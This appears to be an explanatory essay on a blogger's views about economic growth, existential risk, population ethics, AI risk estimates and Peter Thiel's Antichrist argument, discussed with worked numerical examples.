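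Many effective altruists favour "differential progress", speeding up protective technologies while slowing down dangerous ones. Crawford was sympathetic but could not see what anyone would do next. He thought it much more obvious that people could add a percentage point or two to annual economic growth than that they could stop an AI catastrophe, since economists have history and data to learn from. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that nobody can run an experiment on the whole world economy either, but researchers can test safety methods on existing AI systems within hours or weeks. Shah conceded that the historical data was a real advantage, perhaps even tenfold, but not a thousandfold.

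The author thought much depended on the particular technology. A cheap malaria vaccine is very unlikely to lead to superintelligent AI within two decades, so existential risk is a poor reason to oppose it. But if advanced AI is about a century away, there may be more reason to worry about growth. When Hartree asked what the essay had concluded, the author answered "eh". The author found some arguments for growth on grounds of existential risk plausible but not very compelling.

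The author still suspected that a practical programme for progress, if someone wrote one, would suit people worried about extinction. One proposal was to admit many more skilled immigrants, especially Chinese scientists in AI, biotechnology, electrical engineering and physics. This proposal is a good test of the idea, but the result is unclear, because more scientists might make a country's AI research safer or only make it faster.

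### Moral progress and moral change

The claim that growth has brought moral gains also assumes that later values are better than earlier ones, though from the outside moral improvement looks the same as mere change. The author questioned this assumption in a forum discussion about "future-proofing" ethics, which means trying to hold moral views that will still look right later. A conservative Christian from several centuries ago might find today's society very sinful, and would have no reason to change their mind just because later generations did. In the same way, people today have no obvious reason to adopt future sexual norms that they would consider reprehensible.

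AppliedDivinityStudies answered the claim that rights and dignity have steadily spread to more people with two objections. The first is that if this trend is the evidence, people could extend rights to all humans now, without building a system of ethics first. The second is that the trend is partly an effect of hindsight, because people no longer notice the groups they have stopped caring about. Following the essayist Gwern, the author gave the examples of ancestors, ghosts and the animals that people once worshipped.

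Ancestors are a better example than ghosts. Most people stopped caring about ghosts because they stopped believing in them, which is a change in factual belief and not necessarily in values. Everyone agrees that ancestors lived, yet fewer people now feel bound by duties to them. Even so, the objection weakens only part of the case for growth. The Christian in the author's example would presumably have been glad that fewer children die. Better health looks good by the standards of almost any period, while greater sexual freedom looks good mainly to people who already value it.

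### The repugnant conclusion

The case for putting extinction first usually relies on adding up the value of future lives. According to the total view in population ethics, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a trillion units between them. Twenty trillion people with a tenth of a unit each have two trillion, so their world is better on this view. The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

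*The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* (August 2022) argued that people recoil from the conclusion because they imagine the larger world wrongly. Parfit described its inhabitants as having only "muzak and potatoes", and readers may picture a muddy medieval peasant. But Parfit also wrote that there is nothing bad in these lives, which, taken literally, rules out pain, loneliness, fear, disease and grief. The author compared this world to a Buddhist sanctuary whose members never suffer and enjoy small pleasures, such as sunshine or a simple meal, and was happy to endorse such a world.

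Much of this picture's appeal comes from its enlightened adults. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel uses the example of a vast number of oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. Those lives contain nothing bad either, but few people would call them a nirvana, and on the total view, enough of them would still be better than ten billion flourishing humans.

One commenter pointed out that if a life without any suffering is only barely worth living, then the lives of people today, which all contain suffering, may not be worth living. The author found this "entirely plausible" and did not think low suicide rates refuted it, because people have many reasons to go on living, including the harm their death would do to those who love them. The author argued that someone who suspects the years ahead will be bad should take more risks to change their life, since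 it might get much better.

The survey evidence is less bleak. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, describes two studies. In one, people rated their lives, and in the other, different people said where on the scale life stops having positive value. Together, the studies suggest that 5–10% of lives fall below that point, though combining answers from different groups is a rough method. Another commenter objected that many people in poverty consider their lives worth living, and that it is presumptuous to tell them otherwise.

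A third commenter suggested that people may value their projects and relationships even when their moment-to-moment experience is unpleasant, much as a cold and footsore hiker may still want to reach the end of the hike. The author was reluctant to count anything beyond experience. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a perfect simulated life, but the author suspected that these people mainly fear being trapped or losing track of what is real. The author also reported being content to play video games all day.

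Setting the bar this high also has an awkward implication for lives below it. If a perfectly tranquil life is neutral, a tranquil life with one mosquito bite is slightly bad, and the total view implies that enough such lives are worse than a smaller population in agony. The author accepted this conclusion and attributed resistance to it to a failure of imagination. Most people would rather see one person punched in the gut than ten punched in the arm, and the author saw no reason for the principle to change with enormous numbers. Someone who thinks that no number of mosquito bites can outweigh torture would reject one of the intermediate steps.

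The most damaging reply was that the total view does not require the larger world to be free of suffering. Lives with eleven good experiences for every ten equally bad ones would also be barely worth living. If their total matched that of the author's sanctuary, the total view would rank the two worlds equally, although one of them is full of pain. Accepting the sanctuary therefore does not make the conclusion as a whole acceptable. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, defends the conclusion for barely worthwhile lives in general, which is harder, and argues that the intuition against it could be distorted in several ways.

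## What the author has said about AI

The author has written little about AI, and the fullest statement is a comment under someone else's post. In *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* (2022), Grant Demaree sorted about 20 blogs that Scott Alexander recommended by whether their writers considered misaligned AI (advanced AI with goals that conflict with people's) one of the most important existential risks. Demaree placed Applied Divinity Studies in the group that explicitly agreed, because one sentence in the 2021 review of Cowen's book put AI at "about half of all possible existential risk".

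AppliedDivinityStudies replied that this was not a considered view and that the review had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates at face value to have a number to work with. The author thought AI risk was important, but had nothing "particularly smart to say" about it and saw no value in contributing without first learning much more.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are his own judgments of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

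| Source of the risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for 60% of Ord's total, or about 53% of the sum of the separate risks, so "about half" is a fair summary. Ord warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He has also explained that his one-in-ten figure for AI combines two guesses: an even chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Someone who now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century,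 but keeps Ord's second guess, would put the risk at nearly one in five. The author used Ord's final figure without examining either guess.

Every couple of years, the author feels bad about neglecting AI risk and spends a few days studying it. From these attempts, the author concluded that they are "bad enough at thinking about AI Risk" to justify not working on it full-time. A few days is a short trial for such a difficult subject, and someone could do more than write an occasional essay without working on it full-time. Still, the decision is consistent with "Beware the Casual Polymath", which warns against trusting people outside the subjects they know well.

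Demaree wanted popular bloggers to write about AI risk more often and suggested they get help from someone knowledgeable. One commenter replied that experts have little spare time and that most bloggers could not get any of it. Nintil's writer thought a single post could be worth publishing even without new ideas, since one more endorsement might slightly raise the odds that somebody acts. The author's comment does not address this argument, which depends only on readers trusting the blogger's judgment about what is serious.

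The author therefore holds that AI risk matters, but commits to very little else. In this comment and later ones on the EA Forum, the author gives no date for the arrival of advanced AI, offers no probability of their own and proposes no policy. The closest the author has come to practical advice is the general call for quick work on safe AI and for international cooperation, along with a remark in the FTX essay that AI safety could not readily absorb much more money. The author expected to contribute mostly through abstract philosophy, and two of the later EA Forum comments are abstract philosophy.

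### Acting on a guess

The first is about a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You are almost certain the stranger is lying, but if you judge the offer by multiplying the chance of the reward by its size, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Some people think the case for working on AI safety has the same flaw.

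Lewis (2022) argued in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that this worry is unwarranted for probabilities of one in a million or more. People routinely guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots rehearse for a failure just after take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids, although the chance of a planet-killing collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Other things being equal, work on a risk that is a thousand times smaller is a thousand times less promising, but this is no reason to dismiss the work without doing the calculation.

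AppliedDivinityStudies mostly agreed but thought Lewis had misunderstood the source of the anxiety. People worry about being fooled when a probability is both tiny and very uncertain. The chance of an engine failure can be estimated from a long record, but no such record exists for the effect of one person's year of AI safety research. Expert surveys don't provide that estimate either. One of Lewis's commenters cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, but this figure doesn't measure how much one more safety researcher would change.

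The author did not name the five uncertain factors in the example, but they might be the chance that dangerous AI arrives, the chance that it causes a catastrophe if nobody does more safety work, the chance that research can prevent this, the chance that developers use the results, and one researcher's share of the achievement. Suppose that each has a tenfold range, from about a third of the best guess to about three times it. The product has the full 100,000-fold range only if all five factors could be at the top of their ranges together, or all at the bottom.

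If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, because some will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold range is one unit wide. The widths of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so five of them make a range √5, or about 2.24, units wide, which is a factor of 10^2.24, or about 170. The true value would then probably lie within a factor of 13 of the best guess in either direction. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because someone who is too excited about AI may overestimate several factors at once.

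Whether so much uncertainty matters depends on what else the money could do. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 person-years of research would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Each person-year would then lower it by an average of one in ten million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that would save 800 lives on average. If a person-year costs $200,000, the same money would save about 40 lives through the best global health charities, at Berger's figure of $5,000 per life.

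| Errors in the five factors | Low end | Best guess | High end | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 lives | 800 lives | 10,000 lives | 40 lives |
| All in the same direction | 2.5 lives | 800 lives | 250,000 lives | 40 lives |

An estimate with a 170-fold range is good enough to make the decision if the errors are independent, because research then does better even at the low end, but not if the errors all go the same way.

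The example also shows a problem with Lewis's threshold. One year of research has a one-in-ten-million effect, which is below the threshold, even though the whole programme's one-in-a-thousand effect is far above it. Lewis acknowledged that people can divide almost any sensible precaution until each part looks negligible. Looking both ways before crossing a road does very little good on any one occasion but is well worth doing over a lifetime.

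The philosopher Richard Chappell suggested in the comments that even a chance far below one in a million is not "Pascalian" if solid evidence supports it. He was suspicious of gambles whose probabilities are both extremely small and more or less made up, and cited Holden Karnofsky's argument that people should adjust such estimates heavily downwards, especially when they come with claims of enormous impact. A commenter who appears to be Lewis agreed that someone who finds AI risk outlandish might reduce their estimate by several orders of magnitude, but added that they should then act on the reduced figure. This also answers the author's worry, since it turns a vague unease into a number that can be compared with others. The discount is hard to choose, and it can change the conclusion. In the example above, research still comes out ahead if the estimate is divided by ten, which leaves 80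 lives, but global health does if it is divided by a hundred, which leaves eight.

Another commenter said that safety research might do harm, for example by accidentally helping developers build more powerful AI. Multiplying five positive numbers always gives a positive answer, however much it is discounted, so this kind of estimate can't account for that possibility.

### If the future is bad

In the second comment, AppliedDivinityStudies defended longtermism against the worry that the coming centuries may contain more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction might make things worse. AppliedDivinityStudies thought this worry does little to weaken the main longtermist claims, for two reasons. First, longtermists can also try to improve the future, for instance by preventing a stable totalitarian state from taking over the world. Second, nobody knows how good the future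 will be, so humanity should survive long enough to find out rather than make an irreversible decision based on today's vague impressions.

The first reply changes which risks deserve attention. Longtermists already have reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's prospects for good. But someone who expects bad futures to be common should put more effort into preventing tyranny and less into survival alone. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, goes further in arguing for improving the future. It argues that focusing only on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, and that people can also do a great deal to make a surviving civilisation better. *Better Futures*, a collection from the same group, includes proposals for preventing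 autocracy after advanced AI arrives and for keeping humanity's options open, which are similar to the author's two replies.

The second reply relies on the fact that extinction is irreversible, whereas survivors can change their minds. Its strength depends on how bad the bad futures are and how often people would correct them. Suppose that good and bad futures are equally likely, that a good one is worth +1, and that extinction is worth 0. If a bad future is worth −1, survival has an expected value of 0, so any chance of turning a bad future into a neutral one makes survival better than extinction. If a bad future is worth −2, the expected value of survival is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, and people would have to correct more than half of the bad futures for survival to be better.

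The EA Forum post *How I learned to stop worrying and love X-risk* points out a tension in trusting later generations to decide. Many people worry about existential risk precisely because humanity's destructive power is growing faster than its wisdom. The worst futures may also be the hardest to correct, since a totalitarian government would not let its subjects debate whether their society should continue. The author's second reply therefore depends on the success of the first.

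In the 2022 LessWrong comment, the author promised work on whether an "optimized dystopia" would be more bad than an optimized utopia would be good. This is the right question, as the change from −1 to −2 shows, but the work does not seem to have appeared. "The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't" followed about ten weeks after Demaree's post, but it deals with lives that are barely worth living, not with the best or worst outcomes.

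### Thiel and the only technology that is moving

In 2025 the author wrote about AI again, to correct a reading of Peter Thiel. Thiel believes that the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, will gain power by promising to protect people from catastrophe. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026, and has co-written two essays on it for the journal *First Things*.

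An EA Forum post tried to set out the argument that effective altruists are the Antichrist, without endorsing or criticising it. As the post summarises it, the Antichrist will create a stagnant world state in the name of peace and safety. AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, so the Antichrist will try to slow and regulate it. Effective altruists want to do the same, also in the name of peace and safety.

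The evidence for the premise about AI was a remark from Thiel's *New York Times* interview: "If you don't have A.I., wow, there's just nothing going on." AppliedDivinityStudies read this as a complaint and quoted another interview, in which Thiel asked why AI should be the only technology that matters. In the 1960s, he said, "technology" also meant new medicines, spaceships, supersonic aircraft and better crops. Later it came to mean only computing, and now it may be narrowing to AI alone. Thiel called this a sign of the stagnation that people should be trying to escape. He also said that a future built around the next language models would probably leave power with a few companies, which made him uncomfortable.

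The author is right about Thiel's attitude, but the correction refutes only part of the premise. Thiel can believe that only AI is advancing and still regret it. He rejects the stronger claim that nothing else could advance. In another remark quoted in the post, he compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and said he was not sure it would end the stagnation. A more accurate premise would be that AI is the only major technology now advancing quickly, and that it may not end the stagnation.

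The next step of the argument still holds after this correction, because anyone who wanted a stagnant world would still have a reason to stop the one technology that was advancing. The correction matters more for what someone who shares Thiel's fears should do. Speeding up AI would not be enough, and they would also want to revive progress in medicine, nuclear power and transport. They might even support some limits on AI companies, if those limits kept power from becoming concentrated.

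The conclusion about effective altruists fails whichever version of the premise is correct. Even if the Antichrist would want to slow AI down, it doesn't follow that everyone who wants to slow it down is the Antichrist, since people can favour the same policy for different reasons. Thiel accepts that some apocalyptic fears about AI are serious. He disagrees with people who want to slow it down because he considers a society with no growth even more dangerous. The author doesn't address that claim in the forum comment.
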